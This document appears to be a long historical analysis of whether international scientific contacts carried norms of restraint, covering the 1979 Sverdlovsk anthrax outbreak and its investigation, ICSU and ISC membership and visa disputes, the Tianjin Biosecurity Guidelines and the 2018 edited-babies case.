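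The dispute tested the network because Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger on biological weapons, used Pugwash to investigate it. In June 1986 he asked its secretary-general, Martin Kaplan, to renew an earlier request to Soviet officials. Kaplan raised it with a Soviet ambassador in July, and by the end of August Meselson was in Moscow, talking to four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak.

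Meselson (1986), in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, recorded the physicians' account. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and said that all the dead had intestinal anthrax. They attributed the outbreak to a single 29-ton batch of animal feed, made from slaughterhouse waste that a local plant had failed to sterilise properly. Private owners, they said, had fed it to their animals and then sold the meat. They showed Meselson 14 autopsy photographs and gave him leaflets from 1979 that warned against uninspected meat. Meselson had questions, and typed "(how?)" next to an estimate that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat.

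The most senior of the four, Pyotr Burgasov, was a deputy health minister and a general who had helped lead the country's biological defence programme alongside Smirnov. In April 1988 he and two colleagues presented their account at the US National Academy of Sciences, Johns Hopkins University and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. More than 200 scientists and arms control specialists took part.

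That September, in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, an article in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, Meselson called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks". He still wanted more documents and access to the military site for foreign scientists, but he also wrote that the American version needed an objective review. The newsletter's front page went further, calling the evidence for the American charges "largely discredited".

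Meselson's mistake is easier to understand because much of what he heard was true. The physicians had treated real patients, the authorities had issued the leaflets during the outbreak, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of anthrax. Little was known about intestinal anthrax in people. Meselson also had reason to doubt American intelligence. Wade's *Method & Madness* (1994) recounts how Meselson had recently shown that "yellow rain", which Washington had presented as a Soviet toxin weapon in Southeast Asia, was bee excrement.

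### Mapping the cases

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson could work in the city itself. He and a team of American and Russian colleagues went there in June 1992 and again in August 1993. They published their results as Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so they had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources:

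- an official list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate their families
- interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors, to find out where they had been before they fell ill
- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- hospital lists, and the case histories of five survivors

The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of them survivors, and worked out where each had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty of these locations fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

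Nine of the 66 patients lived and usually worked outside the affected strip of the city. But five of them had attended classes for military reservists at an army base inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. They had gone home each evening, which suggested that they had been exposed during the day. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown along the strip for most of 2 April. For the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away, and the first confirmed deaths were on 5 April.

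Contaminated meat could not easily produce this pattern, since people would have carried the meat home in all directions. Autopsies separately supported the same conclusion. Russian pathologists who examined the bodies in 1979 found that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson (1993) reported this finding in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, before the mapping was finished.

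The 1994 study established where the spores came from and on which day, but not what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, while American intelligence had suggested about ten kilograms. Wade pointed out that the smaller amount could have come from a large research experiment, and the convention allowed research. He also asked why, in that case, Moscow had lied so elaborately. Zilinskas says the accident happened at a production plant and that the site mainly mass-produced microbes for weapons. If so, the Americans were right about the violation, even if they greatly overestimated the leak.

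In two months, Pugwash had obtained a meeting that Meselson had sought for years, and that meeting helped a false account reach some of the most respected scientific institutions in the United States. The same contacts were useful later, after the Russian state had changed. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four physicians Meselson met in 1986, became a co-author of the 1994 study, and Burgasov supplied documents about the dead livestock. Russian officials now wrote letters of introduction for foreign investigators, who could knock on doors and read gravestones without relying on what a ministry chose to show them.

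### Defectors, inspectors and exchange scientists

American newspapers had reported suspicious facilities in several Soviet cities, including Sverdlovsk, even before 1979, but outsiders learned the programme's full scale only from the defectors. According to Pasechnik's New York Times obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001), he gave British intelligence its first detailed picture of Biopreparat in 1989, and Alibek confirmed it in 1992. Each had a motive to stress how much he knew, but they had held different posts and left at different times.

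Alibek is less reliable on events outside his own career. He concluded that the Red Army had used tularaemia against German troops in the Second World War, decades before he joined the programme (Los Angeles Times, 2007). Zilinskas finds that in those years the Soviet Union put more effort into protecting its soldiers from natural disease than into biological weapons.

Pasechnik's information allowed Western governments to make specific demands. British and American specialists visited several Biopreparat institutes in 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. He also said the KGB had acknowledged a military cause for the anthrax. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its biological sites, but it never opened the military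 institutes. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have again claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

There is little sign that exchanges between the American and Soviet academies of sciences revealed any of this. Donald Ellis, a professor at Northwestern University, was in Sverdlovsk with his family on such an exchange from mid-April to mid-May 1979, while the local authorities were vaccinating thousands of people and putting up posters about anthrax. He later told journalists that he had heard nothing of the outbreak until he returned to the United States. This is only one case, and Ellis had come to work at an institute of chemistry and physics, not to look for weapons. But the Soviet Academy would have been little help to a visitor who was looking for them. Five of its institutes carried out work under the secret decrees, so some of the people who could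 have warned American colleagues were themselves involved in the programme.

### Norms without verification

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same convention, which did not provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its weapons and, apart from a small stock that the CIA kept, destroyed them. So a lack of verification does not by itself make a state cheat. But it made cheating less risky for a government that wanted the weapons anyway, and it left honest Soviet scientists with no good way to find out that the KGB was wrong about the United States.

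Inspections might not have been enough either. Biopreparat hid weapons work inside institutes that also did legitimate research, and the military sites were closed. SIPRI's trial inspectors in the 1960s had practised looking for weapons work hidden in legitimate institutes, but only in laboratories that invited them in. A convention with inspections would at least have let other governments ask to see Compound 19 in 1979. A refusal would have been informative, and Meselson would have had more to check the physicians' story against.

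This case is poor evidence that scientists' norms usually fail, since historians study it because the failure was so large. A biologist who quietly steered his institute away from weapons work would have left little evidence, and nobody knows how many did. Conditions in Soviet biology were also unusual. The field was recovering from decades of political persecution, the state was almost its only employer, and a few rooms of ordinary equipment could conceal forbidden work. Scientists who can get funding outside the state, or whose work requires installations that a satellite can photograph, may find a norm easier to keep.

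## Institutional records: keeping science open across the blocs and the Taiwan Strait

While five institutes of the Soviet Academy of Sciences did secret work on biological weapons, the Academy belonged to the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), the main world organisation of scientists. ICSU was independent of governments and brought together international unions for single disciplines, such as physics or geography, with national academies and research councils. It had 20 unions and 71 national members when Crump reported on its finances during the apartheid era in *Funding Crunch, Politics Plague Science Council*.

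ICSU's resolutions and membership decisions are dated, so they are more reliable than memoirs for establishing which scientists could meet and when. They are less useful for explaining why governments gave way. Union officers wrote many of the histories, as *What Kind of Institution is IUPAP?* points out.

### From exclusion to universality

ICSU grew out of the International Research Council, which delegates from twelve Allied nations set up between October 1918 and July 1919 to control scientific relations between countries. According to Fox, a historian of science, the council's guiding principle was that Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire should have no place in it, and that their scientists should stay away from its congresses. The council dropped the ban in 1926, but German scientific organisations declined to join. It became ICSU in 1931.

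ICSU later claimed, in its statement *Israeli scholars*, that it had upheld the universality of science ever since 1931. The universality principle is the rule that scientists may take part regardless of citizenship, politics or place of work. The written rule developed more slowly than ICSU's claim suggests:

- **1958.** ICSU's general assembly declared that membership had "no implication" of recognising a government or country. This helped academies join but did nothing about visas.
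- **1963.** The assembly promised to take "all measures within its powers" to let scientists attend meetings without political discrimination.
- **Statute 5.** One version, which the reference entry *International Council for Science* reproduces, covered freedom of association, expression, communication and movement, and access to data. It ruled out discrimination by citizenship, religion, political stance, race, sex and several other traits. It also required ICSU to respect "the independence of the internal science policies" of its national members.
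- **2011.** ICSU put more weight on scientists' responsibilities. Its revised principle asked them to work with integrity and to recognise the "benefits and possible harms" of science.
- **2025.** ICSU had merged with its social science counterpart in 2018 to form the International Science Council (ISC). The International Science Council's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2025) set out three freedoms and four responsibilities. They no longer list the forbidden grounds of discrimination, which were still in the text that the International Science Council's *Revised ISC Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2023) proposed to amend.

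### Visas for East German scientists

The first long fight over the principle was with Western governments. Most of them did not recognise East Germany as a state, so its citizens could not use their passports to visit NATO countries and needed a temporary travel document from an Allied office in West Berlin. After East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, the office issued fewer and fewer documents, and in January 1962 NATO confirmed that the ban applied in all its member states.

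*Globalizing Physics*, a history of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP), traces the dispute through the archives. The union had admitted an East German committee in 1960, over the objections of West German physicists who said they represented all of Germany. In July 1962 no East German physicist could attend the union's semiconductor conference in Exeter. Its president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, wrote to NATO's assistant secretary general for scientific affairs, who never replied. ICSU's president wrote to the academies of the countries that ran the travel office and asked them to lobby their governments.

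In the spring of 1963 those countries offered a trial compromise: East Germans could travel if they joined an "all-German" delegation. Some went to a geophysics conference in California that August. But the East German academy discouraged its members from joining such delegations, and the authorities refused exit permits to nine scientists who wanted to attend a crystallography congress. Eastern European governments began refusing visas to West German physicists. That November ICSU's assembly in Vienna adopted its resolution on free circulation and, according to Physics Today's *ICSU and IUPAP*, created a special committee to examine the problem.

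NATO dropped the all-German condition at about the same time, though mostly for other reasons. *Globalizing Physics* concludes that the union's leaders drew attention to the ban but did not end it. Denmark's ambassador did more by telling the alliance that Gustav Hertz, a famous East German physicist, had been unable to come to Copenhagen to present a medal to Niels Bohr's widow, and that Danish scientists had reacted sharply. Scientists therefore seem to have had some influence, but through a national government that already disliked the policy.

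Travel restrictions eased slowly. The travel office announced looser rules in April 1964, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1964), but France and Italy still refused many applicants that year. Physics Today's *Visa restrictions eased* (1966) reported further changes, and the Allies relaxed the rules again in June 1969. By then Britain was refusing fewer than one East German applicant in a hundred, according to the minister Fred Mulley (Hansard, 1969).

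The dispute also led ICSU's assembly to recommend a visa procedure in September 1974, with a penalty for host countries that withheld visas. The procedure is reproduced in ICSU's *Statutes of the International Council of Scientific Unions (Excerpts)*. Before a meeting, organisers should promise in writing that genuine scientists would get visas, and scientists should apply at least three months ahead. If the host country had not granted or promised the visas a month before the meeting, the union should withdraw its sponsorship and hold no more meetings there until things improved. ICSU would keep a record of cases for other unions to consult.

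### Two academies and one China

The International Geophysical Year was a programme of the International Council of Scientific Unions in which scientists from more than 60 countries observed the Earth, its atmosphere and nearby space between July 1957 and December 1958. The People's Republic of China had prepared to take part but withdrew shortly before it began, because the organisers had accepted a committee from Taiwan. The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics had the same problem when it offered membership to the physical societies of both sides. Taiwan's accepted, and the society in Beijing then refused.

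ICSU's 1958 declaration was meant to include scientists everywhere by keeping questions of political recognition out of science. It let organisations in Taiwan belong without anyone having to decide which government was China's. But Beijing held that admitting a second Chinese member implied that there were two Chinas, whatever the statutes said about recognition, so the declaration helped keep out scientists from the world's most populous country.

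Mainland Chinese scientists stayed out of ICSU for 25 years after the withdrawal. In 1982 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) joined under a formula that listed both CAST and the existing member under China, and described the existing member as the academy located in Taipei. Beijing got a name for the academy that did not suggest a separate state, while the academy kept its membership but gave up any claim to speak for all of China. The Olympic movement had adopted a similar compromise in 1979. By then Beijing held China's seat at the United Nations and was sending students to the West, so its new foreign policy probably explains the timing better than any persuasion by ICSU.

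The ISC's statutes still refer to a "country, territory or region", so the ISC doesn't have to decide what counts as a state. If several national academies represent the same place, they have to agree on a single vote or split it.

CAST, founded in 1958, is a federation of Chinese scientific societies with local branches across the country. Its constitution describes it as a mass organisation of scientific and technical workers under the leadership of the Communist Party, and as a bridge linking them to the party and government. A party committee inside CAST directs its work, and its public activities reflect the party's role. In October 2025 it ran a month of more than 60 international events. *CAST debuts 'International Month' to strengthen global science bonds* (2025), a release from the state-run site China.org.cn, described the programme as guided by the Chinese government's "four global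 initiatives".

So foreign scientists who work with China through CAST are dealing with part of the state as well as with colleagues. That may help if they want the leadership to hear a proposal, but it also makes CAST's statements poor evidence of what Chinese scientists think, because a member society that disagreed with the party would be unlikely to say so through CAST.

### Boycotts over imprisoned Soviet scientists

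In the late 1970s the threat to universality came from scientists themselves. In 1978 a Soviet court sentenced the physicist Yuri Orlov to seven years in a labour camp for his work in a human rights monitoring group, and the computer scientist Anatoly Shcharansky received thirteen years of prison and camp soon afterwards. In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the country's hydrogen bomb and by then its best-known dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. In protest, thousands of Western scientists pledged to limit or stop their cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint symposia with the Soviet Academy.

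The scientific unions disapproved of boycotts. In 1975 IUPAP's secretary general listed them alongside visa refusals as obstacles to free circulation. ICSU's board took the same position much later on boycotts connected with the Middle East. ICSU accepted that people might want to show disgust at a government, but argued that doing so "through the medium of individual scholars" sacrificed an important principle of freedom.

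Supporters of the boycott could answer that the Soviet Union had broken the principle first, since a physicist in a labour camp has no freedom of movement or communication. They were also acting as individuals, and no rule obliged American scientists to spend their sabbaticals in Moscow. Both sides wanted Soviet scientists to be free to work with foreigners, but they disagreed about whether a boycott would help.

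The evidence does not show whether the boycotts or ICSU's defence of contact did more to free Shcharansky, Orlov and Sakharov. Shcharansky left in a prisoner exchange in February 1986, Orlov was released that October as part of another superpower deal, and Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December. The boycotts kept the three men's names in front of Western politicians and may have made holding them more damaging to the Soviet government. But several years of boycott under earlier leaders had freed none of them, so the change of leader was probably decisive and neither approach deserves much credit.

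The boycott was never complete, which limited the harm it did to work on arms control. In 1981 the American academy began regular talks on nuclear weapons with a Soviet group while the symposia remained suspended. Scientists could refuse ordinary cooperation and still continue the talks that mattered most for restraint.

### Russia's membership since 2022

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the International Science Council (2022) expressed its "deep dismay" but warned that isolating important scientific communities was "detrimental to all". The council had members in all the countries involved. In April it referred members to the article on freedom and responsibility in its statutes for guidance. The article opposed discrimination by citizenship but did not address how to treat an academy whose government had started a war.

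Ukrainian officials wanted Russian organisations suspended. Babak (2022), who chaired the Ukrainian parliament's committee on education and science, argued that ending institutional cooperation and memberships until the war stopped would encourage Russian scientists to oppose it. The war's continuation is only weak evidence against this claim, because many organisations never cut their ties.

Scientific bodies reached different decisions:

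- ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies. It cited international sanctions against institutions in the two countries and admitted that individual scientists might suffer.
- The International Geographical Union expelled its Russian committee in July 2022. The International Geographical Union's *Expulsion of the IGU National Committee of Russia* (2022) gave a specific reason: the committee was bound up with the Russian Geographical Society, whose president was the defence minister and whose board of trustees Vladimir Putin chaired. The union went on welcoming Russian geographers as individuals.
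- IUPAP refused to bar any scientist, provided that the work upheld the ethics of science and did not, for example, "contribute to weapons capabilities".

The geographers' approach seems the most defensible because it tied the penalty to who ran the institution rather than to citizenship. It would be harder to apply elsewhere, since many national academies depend on their governments for money, and a strict test of independence would also exclude CAST.

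The argument has now lasted more than four years. Three years into the war, Plastun, a Ukrainian critic, complained that Russian bodies still belonged to the ISC and IUPAP. He also quoted an open letter in which the heads of most Russian universities supported the invasion, which suggests that these institutions were not just bystanders. Ukraine's science ministry set up a working group in 2024 to end Russian memberships, and Odessa Journal's *More than 10 Russian institutions and universities removed from International Scientific Organizations* reports the results since the start of 2025.

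Russia is far from isolated, however. In May 2026 the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences claimed, in Mail.ru's *Красников*, that the academy was represented in 42 international organisations and had increased its agreements with foreign academies from 22 to 27 in a year. A Russian diplomat quoted in TASS's *US invites Russian Academy of Sciences to join Science20* (2026) said that the American academy had invited its Russian counterpart to join the science forum of the G20 group of large economies. Both men had reason to advertise such contacts, but the Americans could easily deny the invitation if the report were false.

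The International Science Council kept its Russian member under its principle of universality, which preserved channels that scientists may need after the war in Ukraine. But the decision greatly reduced its standing among Ukrainian scientists, some of whom had lost their laboratories to the Russian army.

### The ISC in Beijing

On 19 October 2026 the ISC opened its midterm members' meeting in Beijing, with CAST as co-host. China had once walked out of a programme run by ICSU, the ISC's predecessor. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *《北京科学宣言》发布，形成面向 2030 年后全球科学发展共同主张* (2026), reported more than 1,230 participants from 88 countries and regions, and listed two state academies and the city government among the organisers. An ISC vice-president from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a "Beijing Science Declaration". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's most senior leaders,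 received foreign delegates two days later, according to Xinhua's *Çin Başbakan Yardımcısı Ding, Pekin'de 2026 bilim toplantısı temsilcileriyle görüştü* (2026).

According to Global Times (2026), a party-run newspaper, the declaration called for an open and cooperative global science system, the responsible use of AI to address global challenges, and more trust between science and society. Almost any government could endorse these aims. In the Chinese accounts, responsible AI mostly means applying AI to shared problems, and they don't mention any system that nobody should build or any result that nobody should publish. The meeting is good evidence that Chinese and Western scientific organisations can still gather in large numbers, with access to a senior leader, but not that they agree on any limit on what to build or publish.

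### Did openness carry a norm of restraint?

For most of its history, ICSU's principle did not include restraint. The older Statute 5 let national members set their own science policies, which would cover a decision to put biologists to work on weapons. ICSU acknowledges in a brochure that its committees had focused on scientific freedom since 1963, and that only the committee created in 2006 had an explicit duty to emphasise responsibility as well. The Cold War had ended some fifteen years earlier.

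The later wording is only slightly more demanding. The 2011 text called on scientists to recognise possible harms, but they could do so and still go ahead with the research. The 2025 statutes drop that phrase, require research to "satisfy established ethical norms" and call on scientists to contribute to the ethical governance of science. This wording could support a limit on dangerous research if members agreed on one, but the statutes contain no such limit. In a 2025 statement, the International Science Council also warned governments not to close off science beyond "legitimate need". Restraint often means withholding a result, so an organisation devoted to openness will tend to ask those who want secrecy to justify it.

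There are some exceptions. In 1983, when NATO was deploying new missiles in Europe, East German physicists drafted a resolution for IUPAP's assembly urging colleagues to oppose the deployment, and ICSU issued a statement called "Scientists and Peace". But IUPAP never officially endorsed nuclear disarmament. The draft resolution opposed only one side's missiles and came from scientists whose government also opposed them, so it hardly expressed a shared norm. ICSU's environmental committee did more in the mid-1980s, when scientists from both blocs worked on its study of how nuclear war would affect the climate and food supplies. The study gave both sides common causal beliefs but did not recommend a policy.

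IUPAP's 2022 condition about weapons comes closest to a norm of restraint. There is no sign that the union intends to apply it consistently, which would require excluding physicists who work in the weapons laboratories of every nuclear power, including several of its most important members.

### Could scientists punish violators?

Those who put contact first argue that scientists cannot agree on restraint with people they never meet. Lost contact also takes a long time to restore. German organisations stayed away after the ban on them ended, and China was absent from ICSU for a quarter of a century. Robbert Dijkgraaf, who became the ISC's president at the Beijing meeting, told Global Times that the trust built through scientific cooperation often takes decades to develop. The Soviet Academy's foreign ties helped when American seismologists wanted access to Kazakhstan, but the agreement on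 access was bilateral, and Pugwash issued its own invitations. None of the Cold War agreements on restraint can be traced to an ICSU meeting, so universality may have helped maintain a general habit of contact without being essential to any of them.

The opposing argument is that a norm is weak without a penalty, and that almost the only penalty scientists can impose is to cut off access to colleagues, conferences and joint projects. On this view, an organisation that refuses to exclude anyone gives up its one means of enforcement.

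The principle of universality forbids excluding scientists for their citizenship or opinions, but not for their conduct. The International Science Council's assembly can expel a member by a two-thirds vote if it has failed in its obligations or if its affiliation is "no longer deemed appropriate". In principle, the members could make it an obligation not to work on biological weapons and expel any academy that did such work.

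In practice they would have struggled to use such a rule against the Soviet Academy. Outsiders had no detailed account of the programme until Pasechnik defected in 1989. Expulsion would have punished thousands of scientists who knew nothing about the programme, and might not have swayed the leaders who ordered it. A penalty deters a government from cheating only if the government would lose at least as much as it gains by cheating, and a Politburo that thought it was gaining a secret weapon would hardly have valued seats on scientific committees that highly. Exclusion probably matters more to individual researchers, whose careers depend on publishing and attending meetings, which is why a conference's rule on sanctioned institutions could alarm AI researchers so much in 2026.

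Scientists can exclude only those who already take part, so the threat of exclusion depends on contact. It also depends on those excluded having a way to return. Germany's academies had little reason to change their behaviour to please a council that had excluded them for their country's part in a war that was already over.

The 1974 visa rule gave ICSU's unions a way to enforce a norm against governments without violating universality. Anyone could tell whether a scientist had received a visa by the deadline. If a country refused one, the meeting there lost its sponsorship, which the host could regain by changing its practice. The unions used this power to protect travel, where violations were easy to see, but secret laboratories are much harder to detect, and ICSU had no inspectors.

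## Jointly drafted codes: Chinese and Western life scientists

The International Science Council's statutes set no limit on dangerous research, but Chinese and American life scientists have jointly written ten principles for preventing the misuse of biology. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, finished in July 2021, were drafted by Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, engineering and medicine.

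### From a Chinese proposal to a joint text

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2006 that codes of conduct were important. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, China made its first proposal on the subject in 2008 and suggested a model code for biologists in 2015. Experts at Tianjin University then wrote a draft, which China and Pakistan presented to the treaty's review conference in their *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016).

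Wang, Song and Zhang (2021), three Tianjin academics, describe the rest of the process in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*. In June 2018 the university hosted a workshop on the proposal with the Chinese foreign ministry and the treaty's small support unit. There, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of the treaty's meetings, suggested naming the proposal after the city. The Americans and the IAP joined the drafting in January 2021. More than 20 scientists from 16 countries discussed the text at two online workshops that spring, and the IAP endorsed it on 7 July.

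Both governments stayed close to the process. Wang and colleagues acknowledge support from the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department, and the InterAcademy Partnership's statement *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes "close liaison" with the two. Relations between the countries were poor at the time, partly because of the dispute over the origins of Covid-19, yet the work continued. But the Chinese government had been asking for a code for years, so its scientists did not have to persuade it to want one. The drafting is therefore good evidence of contact and some agreement, but almost none that scientists changed a government's mind.

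### What the guidelines ask

The final text is an annex to *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), by China and Pakistan. It covers ethics, law, responsible conduct, research participants, risk management, training, publication, public engagement, institutions and international cooperation. It defines "scientists" to include people who fund, manage or teach biology as well as those who do experiments.

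- **Scientists** should use biology for peaceful purposes, obey the law, know that their work could help someone make a biological weapon, and consider this risk at every stage of a project. They should have regular ethics training.
- **Scientists and journals** should weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the harm it could do.
- **Research institutions, funders and regulators** should make sure that nobody uses expertise, equipment or buildings for harmful purposes. They should also set up ways to monitor and reduce risks, and train scientists.

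Most biologists would find little to object to in the guidelines. They do not identify any experiments that scientists should not do or any kinds of results they should not publish. They set no penalties and create no office where a worried colleague could report a problem. Adoption is voluntary, and institutions can choose which elements to use. In Haas's terms, the drafters agreed on values and a general aim, but not on how to judge whether a particular experiment was too dangerous.

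### How the draft changed

The 2016 draft had nine points, most of which survive in some form. Several were stricter than the final versions.

| Subject | Draft of 2016 | Final text of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Scientists "shall follow" the code | Scientists, institutions and governments are free to adopt elements of it |
| Publication | Restrict or stop the spread of results that non-state groups might misuse or that threaten public health | Balance benefits and harms, and minimise the risks of publishing |
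| Oversight | Monitor risks in real time, and set up an independent committee to review them | Set up "appropriate mechanisms" to monitor and reduce risks |
| Misconduct | Denounce it publicly | Try to prevent it |
| Human subjects | Protect privacy and informed consent | Protect their welfare and apply the highest ethical standards |
| Training | No separate point | Regular ethics training |

In the unofficial English translation of the draft, institutions were also to improve their "censorship mechanism" for publications. The Chinese term, *shenhe*, is closer to "review" or "vetting", and would fit a university committee that reads papers for security risks. But the instruction to restrict or stop the spread of some results was equally clear in both languages. It came closer to restraint than any other part of the draft.

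The Chinese proposal had a stricter rule on publishing research than the international text that followed, which is the opposite of what one would expect if Western scientists had brought the caution. The rule may have been softened because Western scientists value open publication, or because it is difficult to get people from 16 countries to accept a firm rule. The Chinese draft also does not prove that Chinese biologists wanted more restraint, since a government that already controls much of what people publish would find such a rule convenient. Notes from the two workshops would show who asked for which change.

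Some revisions strengthened the text. The draft's rule on publication singled out misuse by non-state groups, although the largest known biological weapons programme belonged to a state. The final version warns of deliberate misuse without specifying by whom, and gives journals and funders their own responsibilities, but it drops the draft's explicit reference to human rights.

### The 2022 review conference

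China and Pakistan asked the treaty's members to endorse the guidelines at their next review conference. SIPRI reports that many states supported this at an expert meeting in September 2021. India's Permanent Mission to the UN was more reserved, counting the guidelines among several useful proposals but suggesting a compendium of guidelines from around the world.

China and Pakistan had invited every member of the convention to co-sponsor their paper, *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), but only Brazil had joined them by the time they resubmitted it. The American and Chinese drafters lobbied together. In October 2022 they published a joint appeal, *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (Cicero, Yuan and colleagues, 2022). In November they organised an event at the conference in Geneva, and the Chinese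 foreign ministry sponsored it. Delegates from Brazil, Pakistan, the Philippines, Cuba and Russia declared their support there, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security Experts Attend Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022). The list includes no Western government, even though the State Department had supported the drafting.

The conference did not endorse the guidelines. UNIDIR's *What's Next?* (2023), by staff of the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that negotiators dropped all references to them. Negotiators also deleted passages on gender and Covid-19. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls the method "consensus by deletion". Every member had to accept the final document, and on the last day Russia refused the section that reviewed the treaty article by article.

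A single objection was enough to remove a passage, and a delegation could object to win something elsewhere, so the deletion is weak evidence of what governments thought of the guidelines. It does show that scientific consensus gives a text little protection once diplomats start trading concessions. The passage was cut even though the drafters came from rival states, 140 academies supported the guidelines, and the proposed sentence only praised a voluntary code.

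The conference left most of its unfinished business to a working group. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the group was still negotiating its report, due in December.

The guidelines have gained more recognition outside the treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) reports that the World Health Organization incorporated them into its guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences, and that China circulated them as a document of the UN General Assembly. Both are further cases of adoption on paper. The ministry also calls the guidelines "the consensus of international scientific community", which overstates the agreement behind a text that about 20 scientists discussed at two online workshops.

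### Did laboratories change their practice?

Some evidence suggests that Tianjin University changed its teaching. Xue (2023), in *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers*, reports that the university had offered two courses on biosafety, ethics and law, based partly on the guidelines, to 1,200 students, including some from fields as distant as architecture. But the university wrote the first draft of the guidelines, so it is a poor basis for generalising about other institutions. Xue, who works there, also acknowledges that life scientists "still lack awareness" of the risks of their research and that empirical evidence is lacking.

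China's biosecurity law, which prohibits developing biological weapons, came into force on 15 April 2021. This was only a week after the first drafting workshop, so the guidelines cannot have caused it.

The American evidence is no more encouraging. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 researchers at a leading US university who directly alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Most felt responsible for managing the risks of their work and thought well of their own efforts, but most also fell short of what guidance documents and codes of conduct expect. The survey shows that researchers can sincerely accept a norm and still not do what it requires. It covered only one university and did not test the Tianjin guidelines, so it cannot show that they had no effect.

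Shang, Mprah and colleagues (2022) survey biosecurity education projects around the world in *Key issues in the implementation of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, and argue that codes leave attitudes "largely unchanged" unless scientists are taught about them. That seems right, though people who run such courses have an interest in the conclusion. A proper test would survey laboratories before and after they adopted the guidelines and compare them with similar laboratories that did not. It would have to measure behaviour, such as how often researchers changed or dropped a project after a risk review, because nearly everyone will agree that biology should be used responsibly.

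### The edited babies of 2018

The norm against heritable human genome editing is a harder test, because someone openly broke it. Heritable editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations inherit. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Britain's Royal Society and two American academies convened a summit on it in Washington. In their closing statement, the organisers accepted laboratory research on embryos but called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate.

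This was much more specific than anything in the Tianjin guidelines. Scientists in all three countries knew what they were not yet supposed to do, but no one had the authority to decide when society had agreed.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, had earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and then worked at Stanford. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced that he had edited embryos and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make the girls resistant to HIV. That same week *The CRISPR Journal* published a set of ethical principles for this kind of medicine that He Jiankui had co-written, but the journal later retracted it.

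Several American scientists had known something beforehand. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when prospective parents gave their consent. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of a pregnancy months before the announcement. Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, has said that he strongly criticised the plan when He described it to him early in 2018. Stanford later concluded that its researchers had not taken part. It is less clear who in China knew, beyond He's team. Investigators in Guangdong province reported that He had forged ethics documents and deliberately avoided supervision.

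The network connecting Chinese and American scientists carried early warning of the breach, but nobody used it in time. Some of those who knew disapproved and may have thought that telling He so was enough. Others may have felt bound by confidentiality or not known whom to tell. The summit's organisers had created no office to receive such a report, and the Tianjin guidelines, written three years after the scandal, did not create one either.

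Within about a day, more than 100 Chinese scientists had signed an open letter that called the experiment crazy. Scientists at the Hong Kong summit condemned it too. The affair threatened the reputation of the Chinese signatories' whole field, so they had reasons besides principle to speak up. But they did so quickly, before the government had finished investigating, which suggests that many of them held the norm themselves.

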